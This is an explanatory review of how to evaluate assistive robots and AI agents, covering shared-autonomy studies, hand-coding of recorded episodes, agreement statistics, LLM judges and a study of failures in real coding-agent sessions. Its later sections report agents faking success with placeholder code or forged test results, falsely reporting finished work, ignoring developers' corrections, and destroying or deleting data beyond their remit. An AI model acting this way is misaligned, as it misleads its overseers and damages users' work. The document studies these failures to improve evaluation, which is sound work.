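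Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant differences between the versions. Participants agreed that the least automated version took more effort than the full automation they had tried earlier, but automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce the effort. A sample this small could miss a moderate preference. The robot carried out every movement by itself in all versions, so the experiment tested who makes the small decisions and provides little evidence about who steers.

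### Feeling in control

**Sense of agency** is psychologists' term for the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. To measure it, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* had 24 people grasp a can with a robotic arm while software had 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the control, without telling them which. Afterwards they rated statements about whether the arm had moved as they wanted and whether they had controlled it.

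Agency ratings fell as the software's share of control rose. A wrong goal can't explain this, because the software had the correct target object every time. The arm also moved only while the person was using the joystick, even at 100%, when the software did all the steering.

The study measured the other half of the tradeoff, better performance, by the length of the hand's path. The software always aimed straight at the object, so giving it a larger share of control shortened the path almost by definition. The reported correlation of 0.52 between agency and path length pools all five settings, so it largely reflects that both depend on the software's share. It doesn't show that people who feel more in control at a given setting take a longer path.

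In a second part of the study, the participants set the share themselves with a dial. It started at 50% for each of the 192 recorded trials:

| Average share during the trial | Trials |
|---|---|
| At or near 50% | 53.6% |
| Around 100% | 20.3% |
| 0% | 4.7% |

Participants may have wanted half the control, or they may just have left the dial at its starting setting. In two-thirds of trials they did not adjust it after the task began, perhaps because they were busy steering. A random starting setting would help distinguish these explanations. Still, participants chose no automation in one trial out of twenty and nearly full automation in one out of five, so a weaker feeling of control evidently did not deter everyone.

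In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust a robotic arm's assistance until it suited them. All 17 settled on a setting. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* reports that people chose these settings over the one that gave the best performance, even after trying it.

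Other researchers have looked for such a tradeoff and did not find one. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, had people guide a robot through a virtual forest with a one-second delay on their commands. In one mode, people could press a button to take full control of the steering. In the other, they nudged the robot's planned path left or right, and the planner worked the nudge into its route. Two experiments with 20 people each showed no significant difference between the modes in workload, completion time or feeling of control. For most measures, the data were three to five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

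The participants still had preferences, and opposite preferences can average out to zero difference. In the first experiment, 11 of 20 preferred to take over the steering, and in the second, 10 of 20 did. Those participants often mentioned control, while those who preferred nudging mentioned effort.

Kalliokoski and colleagues designed the nudging mode after users complained of "fighting against the robot" in an older version, which overrode them as soon as they let go of the joystick. The new mode kept people's adjustments in the plan, and they found it about as controllable as taking over. The researchers did not test the two versions side by side, but the result suggests that a robot can do most of the driving without making people feel less in control if it keeps following their adjustments.

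### Tasks people keep at home

Robots that do whole chores raise the question of who directs them. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people, who rated how much agency they would feel with each. The researchers then fitted a model to the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$\text{agency}=3.37-0.87\,A-2.00\,T+0.98\,AT+1.25\,C$$

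*A* is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, *T* is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and *C* is 1 if the user trusts that third party. Without the trust term, the model predicts:

| Robot | Predicted agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations, then acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

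Two of these robots act alone, yet their scores differ by a full point. Replacing the manufacturer's program with the user's own restored about half the agency people lost with a fully autonomous robot. An operator the user trusts would score 2.6, about the same as the robot that learns from demonstrations.

People's preferences also depended on the chore. For watering plants and bringing in the mail, they most often chose one of the two autonomous robots. They preferred to steer the robot themselves when it had to feed the dog or play a board game with their ill mother. For fetching medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, most ranked the robot they steered first, and one wrote, "I only trust myself here." The fully autonomous robot came last for these chores.

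The participants were 18 to 34 years old, mostly women, and had little experience with robots. They also only imagined using the robots. Someone who has steered a robot to the dog's bowl from another city every evening for a month might be happy to let it go alone. A few participants gave the robot they would steer a lower rating because they doubted they could control it well.

### A coding helper that stops at decisions

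Programmers also want to keep some decisions for themselves. A code-completion assistant may finish a line correctly and then continue into a function the programmer meant to write differently. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to complete only what is predictable and leave the rest to the programmer. They aimed to increase the programmer's empowerment, or control over what happens next.

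The training examples end where the text stops being predictable. A language model reads a program up to some point and gives a probability for each following token (a word or part of a word). The example then contains the longest continuation of *i* tokens for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta$$

where π̂ is the probability of the whole continuation and η is a threshold. At η = 4, that probability must stay above 1/16. If each token has a probability of 0.8, the example can run for 12 tokens. But if the fourth token is a real choice, and the one in the program had a probability of only 0.05, the example stops after three. The method needs no ratings from people and no guess about what the programmer is trying to build.

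Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with this helper and for 15 minutes with the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Trained helper | Untrained helper |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
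| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The 78% is 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Only 11 of the 18 found the trained helper's suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be chance.

Each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained helper and 21 from the other, based on multiplying the number of suggestions by the acceptance rate. A developer who counted accepted suggestions would have chosen the other helper, which most people liked less. With the trained helper, people had about 120 fewer unwanted suggestions to read and reject in 15 minutes.

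It's not clear from the study whether people liked the helper because it stopped at decisions or because it simply said less, since its suggestions were both fewer and shorter. Ellis and colleagues did include helpers trained on fixed or random lengths in tests with a simulated programmer, and theirs did better. They scored each correct program as

$$0.999^{\,0.1\times\text{tokens read}+0.5\times\text{tokens written}}$$

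and each incorrect one as 0. If the programmer writes 200 tokens and reads 2,000 tokens of suggestions, a correct program scores 0.74. If they have to read 4,000, it scores 0.61. This puts a price on the reader's time, which a plain success rate leaves out, but the designers had to choose the price.

The helper was also a small model that completes lines of code in competitive programming problems. People who hand a whole project to a coding agent have different decisions to keep for themselves.

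### When people want to hand over control

One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants had used a robot arm without any automation. He estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth that way would take about 45 minutes. A trial with the feeding robot took a minute and a half on average. At the rate he estimated, keeping direct control of the arm would mean spending most of the day eating a bowl of fruit salad.

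The participants with more severe impairments gave the robot significantly higher ratings than the others. One, who was paralysed from the neck down, disliked approving each step and wanted to give a single command and have the robot "decide everything else". But he wanted to set the speed himself because people eat at different speeds.

Automation can even make people feel more independent. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that fed yogurt to eight people with motor impairments and succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. The one failure happened when someone pressed the stop button by accident. On a five-point scale, participants rated their existing feeding arrangements 3.25 for independence and the robot 4.5.

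People with spinal cord injury were slightly more satisfied with manual control, which seems to point the other way. But after training, they could use it to fetch objects from a shelf, which most of them could not have done without the arm. *Cyber Human Interaction* suggests that manual control gave them a chance to regain autonomy and competence. A challenge that a person can meet is satisfying in a way that a 45-minute struggle for a strawberry is not. A designer therefore can't tell from disability alone how much help someone wants, and can tell even less from the preferences of students and other able-bodied volunteers.

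The household survey suggests that people don't want to automate a task just because it is dull. Fetching a bottle of pills is about as dull as fetching the mail. People were happy to let an autonomous robot fetch the mail, but they wanted to control the robot when it fetched the pills, because a mistake could hurt someone.

Fatigue is the least studied reason. Most of these experiments used tasks that lasted seconds or minutes, too short to show whether a person who enjoys steering the fork at breakfast still wants to at dinner. Preferences do shift with the situation. In a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, participants rated voice commands higher when they ate alone and a touchscreen or button higher when they ate with someone else. A fixed level of assistance could therefore match a person's average preference and still be wrong at many meals. To test whether fatigue changes how much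 help people want, researchers could let them choose the level before each meal for several weeks and record how tired they were.

### Where questionnaires mislead

The researchers learned about the unwanted bites and the feeling of fighting the robot only through questionnaires and comments. But people can be wrong about how well a helper works.

In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), ten people steered a simulated robot by breathing into a straw. A soft sip or puff moved the robot, and a hard one switched between three directions of control. One kind of help replaced commands that the software judged to be unintended, and another blocked them. Participants took the least time with replacement. They took longer with blocking than with no help, but rated blocking as more efficient and easier.

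The three directions were arranged in a circle, so someone who switched the wrong way could still reach the right direction by switching again. The blocking software accepted only the shortest route, so it kept rejecting this detour, and the person had to stop and work out what it would allow. Perhaps this felt efficient because every command that got through was useful. People without help sometimes made three times as many switches as they needed.

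The ratings and times don't establish which kind of help is better. Gopinath and colleagues suggest replacement when delay is dangerous, such as when crossing a street in a wheelchair, and blocking for practice, because it could teach people the right commands.

People also judge software's failures differently from their own. In the feeding experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, eight participants failed to get a bite under full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance. Some blamed the joystick or their view of the plate. A low rating for automation may therefore partly reflect what people blame for failures. The rating still matters, because people who make their own mistakes can at least try something else next time.

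Questionnaires miss some faults because people don't notice them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately made the robot wait five seconds too long before bringing food to the person's mouth, and none of the ten people in the room noticed.

In shared control, the angle between the joystick command and the arm's actual motion could help trace a low rating to particular moments. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, larger average angles went with lower agency ratings. An evaluator could use the log to find the moments with the largest angles, play them back, and ask the person whether they had wanted the help. This would probably identify the case of the fork that kept returning to the wrong place, but it would miss the marshmallow case, because under full autonomy there was no joystick command to compare with the arm's motion.

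## Coding episodes by hand

The feeding robot's log wouldn't show when it picked up the wrong bite, so someone has to watch the recording to find that moment. Researchers turn these recordings into data by **coding**, in which people label episodes with categories from a written list, called a codebook, and then count the labels.

### From recordings to counts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 recorded episodes of a household helper and has time to code 140 of them. The evaluator uses the first 40 to build the codebook, picking 20 at random, the 10 with the lowest returns, and 10 surprising ones, such as episodes with a high return and an angry comment. The bad and surprising episodes add failures that a small random sample would probably miss. But hand-picked episodes can't show how common a failure is, so for the final count the evaluator should draw 100 at random from the remaining episodes.

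Next, the evaluator chooses whether to label each step, each event (a stretch with a start and an end), or the whole episode. If a robot stands in a doorway for 30 timesteps while someone waits, that is 30 obstructed steps but one event. Events suit the four failures best because each failure involves something the helper does and how it affects the person.

Coders then have to agree on when an event begins. *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) covered 201 videos from five experiments, and event start times were one of the two main things its coders disagreed about. When a robot bartender reached for the wrong bottle, one coder started the event as soon as the hand moved towards the bottles. The other waited until it was clear which bottle the robot would grasp. They settled on the participant's viewpoint,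 so the event starts when the participant can see that the robot is about to take the wrong bottle.

A short clip around the visible problem can leave out its cause. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced errors in 619 failed runs of agents that operate a desktop computer. The errors came to light a median of 17 steps after the agent made them. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

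Once the unit is settled, two coders separately read the 40 episodes and describe in plain words what went wrong, without a list of categories. They compare notes, group similar descriptions, and write a definition for each group with rules for what counts and what doesn't. Then they code a few episodes independently, go through every disagreement, and fix the rule that caused it. They repeat this until the rules stop changing, which took three rounds in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

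The coders then freeze the codebook and independently code the 100 random episodes. They calculate their agreement before discussing anything, then reconcile their differences and count the codes. If they find at this stage that a rule is wrong, they should change it and recode everything, preferably with new episodes.

### Building categories or fixing them beforehand

Categories built from the recordings fit what happened in them. *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting* describes how Serholt derived four themes from videos of children working with a robot tutor. But such categories may fit only those recordings, and the next study will probably have different categories, which makes the two studies hard to compare.

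A list of categories fixed before coding allows comparison and can show that an expected failure did not occur. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) fixed 88 categories before classifying 6,967 mistakes by language-model agents. They drew the list from a first reading of failed runs and earlier research. Ten categories never occurred, and 48 mistakes fitted none of the 88.

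One of the ten empty categories was guessing at an ambiguous instruction when the agent should have asked for clarification. It was probably empty because the runs came from benchmarks in programming, terminal use and data analysis, where there is usually nobody to ask. With an assistive agent, it might be one of the most common failures. The list also has categories for misreading the goal and for doing work outside the task, but none for doing a step that the person wanted to do or for getting in the person's way.

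When Rahman and colleagues freely described the mistakes that fit no category, they found agents that faked success, for example with placeholder solutions or forged test results.

Many researchers combine the two approaches. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) recorded people using a coffee-making robot in a university hallway. They fixed the codes for robot errors beforehand and added codes for people's reactions while watching. An evaluator interested in the four failures can similarly start with one label for each and use the first 40 episodes to write rules for borderline cases.

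### A codebook and a coded episode

The following codebook is an illustration. The numbers of seconds are guesses that an evaluator would adjust after reading some episodes.

| Label | Evidence required | Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The helper does a step that the person had said they wanted to do, or had begun | The person stops stirring and answers the phone, and the helper stirs | No label if the person has left the step for 10 seconds |
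| Misread goal | At least two helper actions serve another goal after the person has ruled it out | The helper does one such action and then changes course | No label |
| Ignored correction | The person undoes, stops or rejects an action where the helper can sense it, and the helper repeats or continues it | The helper finishes a movement that it was already making | No label if it stops within 5 seconds |
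| Obstruction | The person waits or detours for at least 3 seconds because of the helper, which has room to move | The helper blocks a drawer while holding a hot pan, with nowhere to put it | No label |
| Other | Something goes wrong for the person and no other label fits | | Describe it in a sentence |

For each label, the coder also judges whether the helper could have known better at the time. This judgment matters most for takeover, because the person may never have shown what they wanted to keep.

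In the example below, a person makes a salad with the help of a robot arm. Beforehand, they told the researcher, but not the robot, that they wanted no cucumber and would add the dressing themselves.

| Time | What happens | Label | Could the helper have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:05 | The person slices tomatoes. The helper puts a cucumber on the board. | None: a reasonable guess | |
| 0:12 | The person puts the cucumber back in the fridge. | None: this is the correction | |
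| 0:20 | The helper puts the cucumber on the board again. | Ignored correction | Yes |
| 0:31 | The helper starts to slice it. | Misread goal, from 0:20 | Yes |
| 0:38 | The person reaches for a cupboard. The helper's arm stays in front of the door for 6 seconds, with free space beside it. | Obstruction | Yes |
| 0:52 | Both reach for the bowl, and the helper pulls back. | None: an unavoidable collision | |
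| 1:03 | The person turns to get the oil. The helper pours a ready-made dressing over the salad. | Takeover | No |
| 1:20 | The salad is finished. | None | |

An evaluator who checks only whether there is a salad would score this episode as a success. The coders may still disagree about 0:12, since the person might only have been making room on the board. They can settle this with a rule that counts moving an object as a correction only if the person returns it to where it came from, rather than just pushing it aside.

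The last column helps the developer decide what to fix. The helper had enough evidence about the cucumber and the cupboard, so it should have used that evidence better. Nothing before 1:03 indicated who should add the dressing, so the helper should have asked. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of failures by a medical robot, makes a related distinction between errors from the system's perspective and errors from the user's perspective, which can occur even when the robot is technically working correctly.

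### Hiding the score and the ending

People who know the outcome of a decision tend to judge the decision by it. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* tested this with 62 doctors who supervise trainees in general practice. They read six cases with an ambiguous diagnosis and scored the trainee's decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or less meant insufficient. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave either a good or a bad outcome for the patient. The same decisions scored an average of 6.26 with a good outcome and 5.25 with a bad one.

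Coders should not see the return, the success flag or the person's ratings until they have finished. Coders who know that a batch contains the worst episodes will also look harder for faults, so the evaluator should mix in ordinary ones. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a software engineer labelled 30 failed runs and 10 successful decoys in random order without seeing the outcomes, and did not flag most of the decoys.

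Even when the score is hidden, a coder may judge a decision by what happens after it. For example, someone who has seen the cucumber go back into the fridge may decide that the helper was wrong to fetch it at 0:05. One way to prevent this is to pause the recording at each of the helper's decisions and have the coder judge that decision before continuing.

But the coder needs the rest of the episode to judge an action's effects. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had language models rate 2,849 actions while revealing more and more of each run. One model recognised only after seeing the full run that certain earlier steps had been necessary for heating a mug. It therefore makes sense to code each episode twice, once pausing at the action to judge whether the helper could have known better, and once with the full episode to see what the action did to the person.

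Rahman and colleagues told their annotators to judge each step by what the agent knew at that point. However, the annotation screen for the data-analysis runs showed the correct answer next to the agent's, along with suggestions from language models. The annotators had instructions to check every step themselves, but such hints can lead two people to choose the same label, which increases their agreement without making them more accurate.

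### Agreement on a rare failure

Suppose two coders look for obstruction in the 100 random episodes. Each marks five, but they have only two in common:

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks it** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **A does not** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 94 of 100 episodes, but they would have agreed on 90 even if they had marked none of the same episodes.

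Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each coder had marked the same number of episodes at random. The probability that both would mark an episode is 0.05 × 0.05, and the probability that both would leave it unmarked is 0.95 × 0.95, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is their sum, 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

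Kappa has the opposite problem, since it can be low for a rare category even when coders seldom disagree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who decided whether 60 animal eyes were acceptable for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those were "yes" and one was "no". If they had agreed on 27 "yes" and 26 "no" ratings instead, kappa would have been 0.77. Tang and colleagues reported plain percentage agreement to avoid this effect, but that measure can make coders look more reliable than they are when a category is rare.

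It is better to report agreement on the failures separately. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes positive agreement, which is twice the number of episodes both coders marked, divided by the total number of marks. In the example it is 4/10, or 40%. Negative agreement, the same calculation for unmarked episodes, is 184/190, or 97%. So the coders agree well on which episodes are free of obstruction but poorly on which ones contain it.

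These figures are also uncertain. By the standard method that Vanbelle and colleagues use, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.37 runs from about 0 to 0.77, so the coders' agreement could be anywhere from almost no better than chance to quite good. To estimate it more precisely, the evaluator can give them extra episodes that probably contain obstruction, such as those with long waits in the log. The evaluator must use these episodes only to measure agreement and leave them out of the failure rate.

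Comparing how often each coder uses a label can also help explain disagreements. Vanbelle and colleagues discuss five obstetricians who classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Pairs agreed on 73% of recordings on average. One doctor called 12 recordings abnormal, while the others called between 6 and 9 abnormal. Without that doctor, average agreement rose to 88%. A difference like this suggests that one coder interprets a rule differently, which the coders may be able to resolve by discussing the rule.

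For each failure, then, a report should give the full table of counts, both kinds of specific agreement, and kappa with its interval. The table also shows how much the disagreement could change the result. At least one coder marked obstruction in eight episodes and both did in two, so obstruction's share of the sample could be from 2% to 8%, depending on how the coders settle the other six.

### What robot researchers have classified

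*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews 52 studies and proposes a taxonomy with two main branches, technical failures and interaction failures. Technical failures come from hardware or software. Interaction failures come from uncertainties in dealing with people, other agents or the surroundings, and include breaches of social norms and human errors.

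The taxonomy also separates **functional severity**, how badly a failure affects the robot's ability to work, from **social severity**, how badly it affects people's willingness to accept the robot's services later. Pouring the dressing did no harm to the robot or the salad, but someone who loves to cook might not want that robot in the kitchen again. An average score can at best reflect functional severity.

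Most of the four failures would fall under interaction failures. Honig and Oron-Gilad found that researchers had paid little attention to these, and that almost all the errors in the studies they reviewed were technical. According to the review *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), Tian and Oviatt later developed a taxonomy of social failures, which Honig and colleagues combined with technical failures.

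Classifying failures by cause helps engineers, but it is difficult for a coder working from video. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of failures in a turn-taking game, points out that users have the same difficulty because they can only infer the cause from what the robot does. The four labels avoid this difficulty by describing only behaviour.

Giuliani and colleagues had two coders who approached the study's 578 error situations differently, one from a technical view and the other from a social one. When a robot said it had not understood, the first coder saw a speech recognition failure, while the second saw nothing wrong because people often ask each other to repeat things. They eventually classified 427 situations as violations of social norms, such as asking again for directions that the person had already given, and 151 as technical failures. They had selected only videos with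 at least one error, so the totals do not show how often the robots failed.

The workshop report *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* describes a later study by the same team, in which participants liked a robot programmed to make mistakes significantly better than one that worked flawlessly. Coders therefore should not take a good rating as a sign that an episode is free of errors.

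Newer work on robot arms uses labels closer to the four failures. *HRIBench* (2026) reports that robots often continued with their original plan after a person had disrupted it. *HABIT* (2026) counts collisions, failures to follow a gesture, and cases where the robot starts its next subtask before the person has finished theirs. Starting too early doesn't clearly fit any of the four labels, which is a good reason to keep "other" in the codebook.

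### Eighty-eight kinds of mistake

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. They counted a step as an error if it was a decision that changed something, rather than just reading a file, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and led the agent away from any path that could still solve the task.

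Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on the step where the first one occurred. A third annotator resolved their disagreements. A language model then assigned each mistake to one of the 88 categories. A second model agreed with it fairly well on the ten broad families (a kappa of 0.66) but poorly on the individual categories (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues drew their conclusions from the families. An evaluator with a much smaller sample has even less reason to use all 88 categories. Both models are from Google's Gemini series, so they may misread some mistakes in the same way.

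Counting only the first mistake in each run, rather than every mistake, changed which failures looked most important. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. One bad plan can cause a long series of failed commands, so a count of all mistakes gives the most weight to the consequences. But the annotators could not identify a single first mistake in 43% of the failed runs, and an analysis of first mistakes leaves those runs out.

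In about 84% of the failed programming and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. The end of a run is therefore a poor place to look for what went wrong. The high figure is partly to be expected, because most steps are correct even in failed runs, and a final step that only reads something can't count as an error by definition.

For assistive agents, the third condition is the weak point of the definition. The helper that poured the dressing did not lead the task away from a finished salad, so the step would count as correct. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap when they searched separately for unsafe actions. Of the 65 they found, 54% were at steps that annotators labeled correct. In one run, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and went on to solve its task.

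*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only errors that contribute to the failure and that the agent does not correct later. This rule would not count an error if a helper puts a box in someone's way and moves it a minute later. The person still had to wait for that minute, so a codebook for assistive agents should include errors that someone later corrects.

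### Language models as second coders

A language model can code thousands of episodes, and some models do it well when the question is simple. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a model with four people who judged 128 runs of a phone agent, and reported a kappa of at least 0.64 between the model and each person. But the main question was whether the agent had completed the task, which is easier to judge than whether the agent took over a step.

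Finding where a run went wrong is much harder. The table shows results for three of the six models Rahman and colleagues tested, on 600 programming runs, 51% of which had failed. The last row is a trivial judge added for comparison. F1 combines the first two columns and is high only if both are.

| Judge | Failed runs it caught | Flags that were right | F1 | First mistake found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
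| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 61% | 70% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 66% | 43% | 7% |
| Flags every run | 100% | 51% | 68% | – |

Two of these models had lower F1 scores than a judge that flags everything. The best model's F1 on the terminal runs was 88%, but flagging everything would score 86% because 75% of those runs had failed. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should make the same comparison before trusting them.

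Another check is to plant faults. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts with a correct run and damages it, such as by removing a step or changing what a tool returned, so the right answer is known. It tests for typical weaknesses in judges, such as preferring the longer of two runs or missing a wrong value passed to a tool. The test must also include the undamaged runs, because a model that flags 70% of damaged runs and 70% of undamaged ones is not distinguishing between them. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether models detect faults that leave the final reply unchanged. For the salad episode, an evaluator could make a copy in which the helper leaves the cucumber in the fridge after 0:12 and check whether the model still applies the label.

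Models also give in to other people's opinions. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model found strong evidence in a database that an agent had completed its task. But it had also received a false statement that an expert had found the opposite, and it concluded, "I defer to the expert's judgment". A model that serves as a second coder should therefore never see the first coder's labels. It may also apply its own standards. Tang and colleagues found that their model reported conflicts where the agent had done something that the model disapproved of but the developer had not objected to.

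If an evaluator knows a model's error rates from a hand-coded sample, they can correct its count:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Here *q* is the share of episodes that the model flags, *s* is the share of real failures that it flags, and *f* is the share of clean episodes that it flags. Suppose the model flags 12% of 10,000 episodes, with *s* = 80% and *f* = 5%. The estimated failure rate is 0.07/0.75, or about 9%. But if only 1% of episodes contain the failure, the same model will flag about 5.8% of all episodes, and six out of seven flags will be wrong. For rare failures, it is better to use the model to choose episodes for people to watch. People should also watch some unflagged episodes to learn what the model misses.

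### Subjectivity, cost and cherry-picking

Hand-coding relies on judgment, but so does designing a score, and a codebook at least makes the decisions about what counts visible, case by case. The agreement figures show how much the result depends on who does the coding, but not whether the coders are right, because two people who trained together can share a misunderstanding. The best check is to play some episodes back to the person who was helped and ask whether they minded. Their memory may be unreliable too, but only they can say whether they wanted to add the dressing themselves.

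The time that coding takes is a more serious problem. Yeh and colleagues note that a single long run of a language-model agent can take an expert hours to trace. Short episodes take less time. If each one-minute game takes five minutes to code, two coders need about 17 hours in total for 100 games. Adding more coders per episode is usually not the best use of money. For the heart-rate recordings, Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that estimating an agreement of about 80% to within 5 points either way would take 144 recordings with three doctors or 95 with eight. Each doctor reads every recording, so the total number of readings would rise from 432 to 760.

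An evaluator with little time can code fewer types of failure by hand. Collisions and long waits are easy to find in a log, so people can concentrate on takeover and misread goals, which take more judgement to identify. Even 20 randomly chosen episodes are worth watching, because a failure that affects a tenth of episodes has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The sample is too small, though, to estimate precisely how often a failure occurs.

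Readers often have good reason to suspect cherry-picking, because a paper can show one dramatic episode without reporting how long it took to find. Random sampling and a frozen codebook prevent this in the count. Evaluators should also explain how they chose the episodes they use as illustrations and how many others got the same label. Publishing the codebook and, where participants allow it, the labelled recordings lets sceptics code the same episodes and check the rate.

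## Misread requests and ignored corrections in records of real sessions

Coding agents edit files and run commands at a developer's request. They leave a written record of each session, including the developer's objections, so researchers can search thousands of real sessions for misread requests and ignored corrections.

### From 20,574 sessions to 16,118 incidents

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories, all of which developers had chosen to make public. They looked for breakdowns that became apparent when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. They call each breakdown an episode, but "incident" is clearer because one session can contain several.

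A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may refer to an instruction in turn 3. For each incident, it wrote a summary and quoted the supporting turns, which produced 29,896 records. In a second pass, the model checked each summary against its quotations and kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%.

In about 40% of the rejected records, the model's criticism was mostly of things that the developer never objected to. In another 36%, the criticism was that the agent had not done something, although exported chats often leave out the agent's actions. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler filter without a list of these typical errors. They read 30 of the extra records it kept, and 27 were false alarms. Two people then read 200 of the records that passed the full filter and judged 93% genuine.

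To build the codebook, two researchers described 100 incidents in their own words and grouped the descriptions. GPT-5.4 labelled all the incidents with this draft, and the researchers read ten from each subcategory to decide which subcategories to split, merge or redefine. After three rounds, they independently labelled 100 incidents and chose the same labels 78% of the time, averaged over six questions about each incident, but agreed on only 65% of the causes. The model matched their reconciled labels 82% of the time.

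### What developers objected to

An incident can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
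| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Confirmed that a feature was complete, though it failed on the next try |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed the format of a presentation in reply to a question |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Used a command that the developer's system did not support |

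In the scrolling example, the developer asked, "could we paginate?" Endless scrolling was a reasonable guess at first. But when the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to, defending its first reading despite the new evidence.

The presentation example is closer to takeover. The developer asked why one slide was in landscape format, and the agent switched the document to a squarer format, which it called portrait. The developer wanted the whole presentation in wide landscape. Tang and colleagues labelled this as both doing too much and misreading intent, two labels that often occur together.

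The violated constraints include many corrections that agents ignored. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the required approval, even after repeated objections. In a more serious case, an agent changed the settings of a database of user accounts and destroyed existing data. The developer objected angrily, but the agent's next change would have deleted the database again. The agent then acknowledged this and wrote that it needed to stop touching the settings.

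The 38.33% includes violations of constraints from the developer's first request, so it doesn't measure ignored corrections alone. In the database case, for example, the published summary doesn't mention an earlier instruction to preserve the data, so the first deletion may have been only a terrible mistake. The second attempt came after an objection, so it was clearly an ignored correction.

Violated constraints made up 49% of incidents in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and 32% in code editors. Their share of all incidents grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while total incidents per user message fell.

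### Why so few incidents have a visible ending

Of the incidents, 1,504 (9.33%) had a visible resolution. Agents may have fixed more, because the label required explicit evidence of a fix and developers who get what they want often just move on to the next request.

Of the 1,504 visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pointed out the problem. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures partly reflect the method, because the study includes an incident only if the developer objects and so leaves out any mistake an agent fixed before anyone complained. They therefore can't show how often agents correct themselves.

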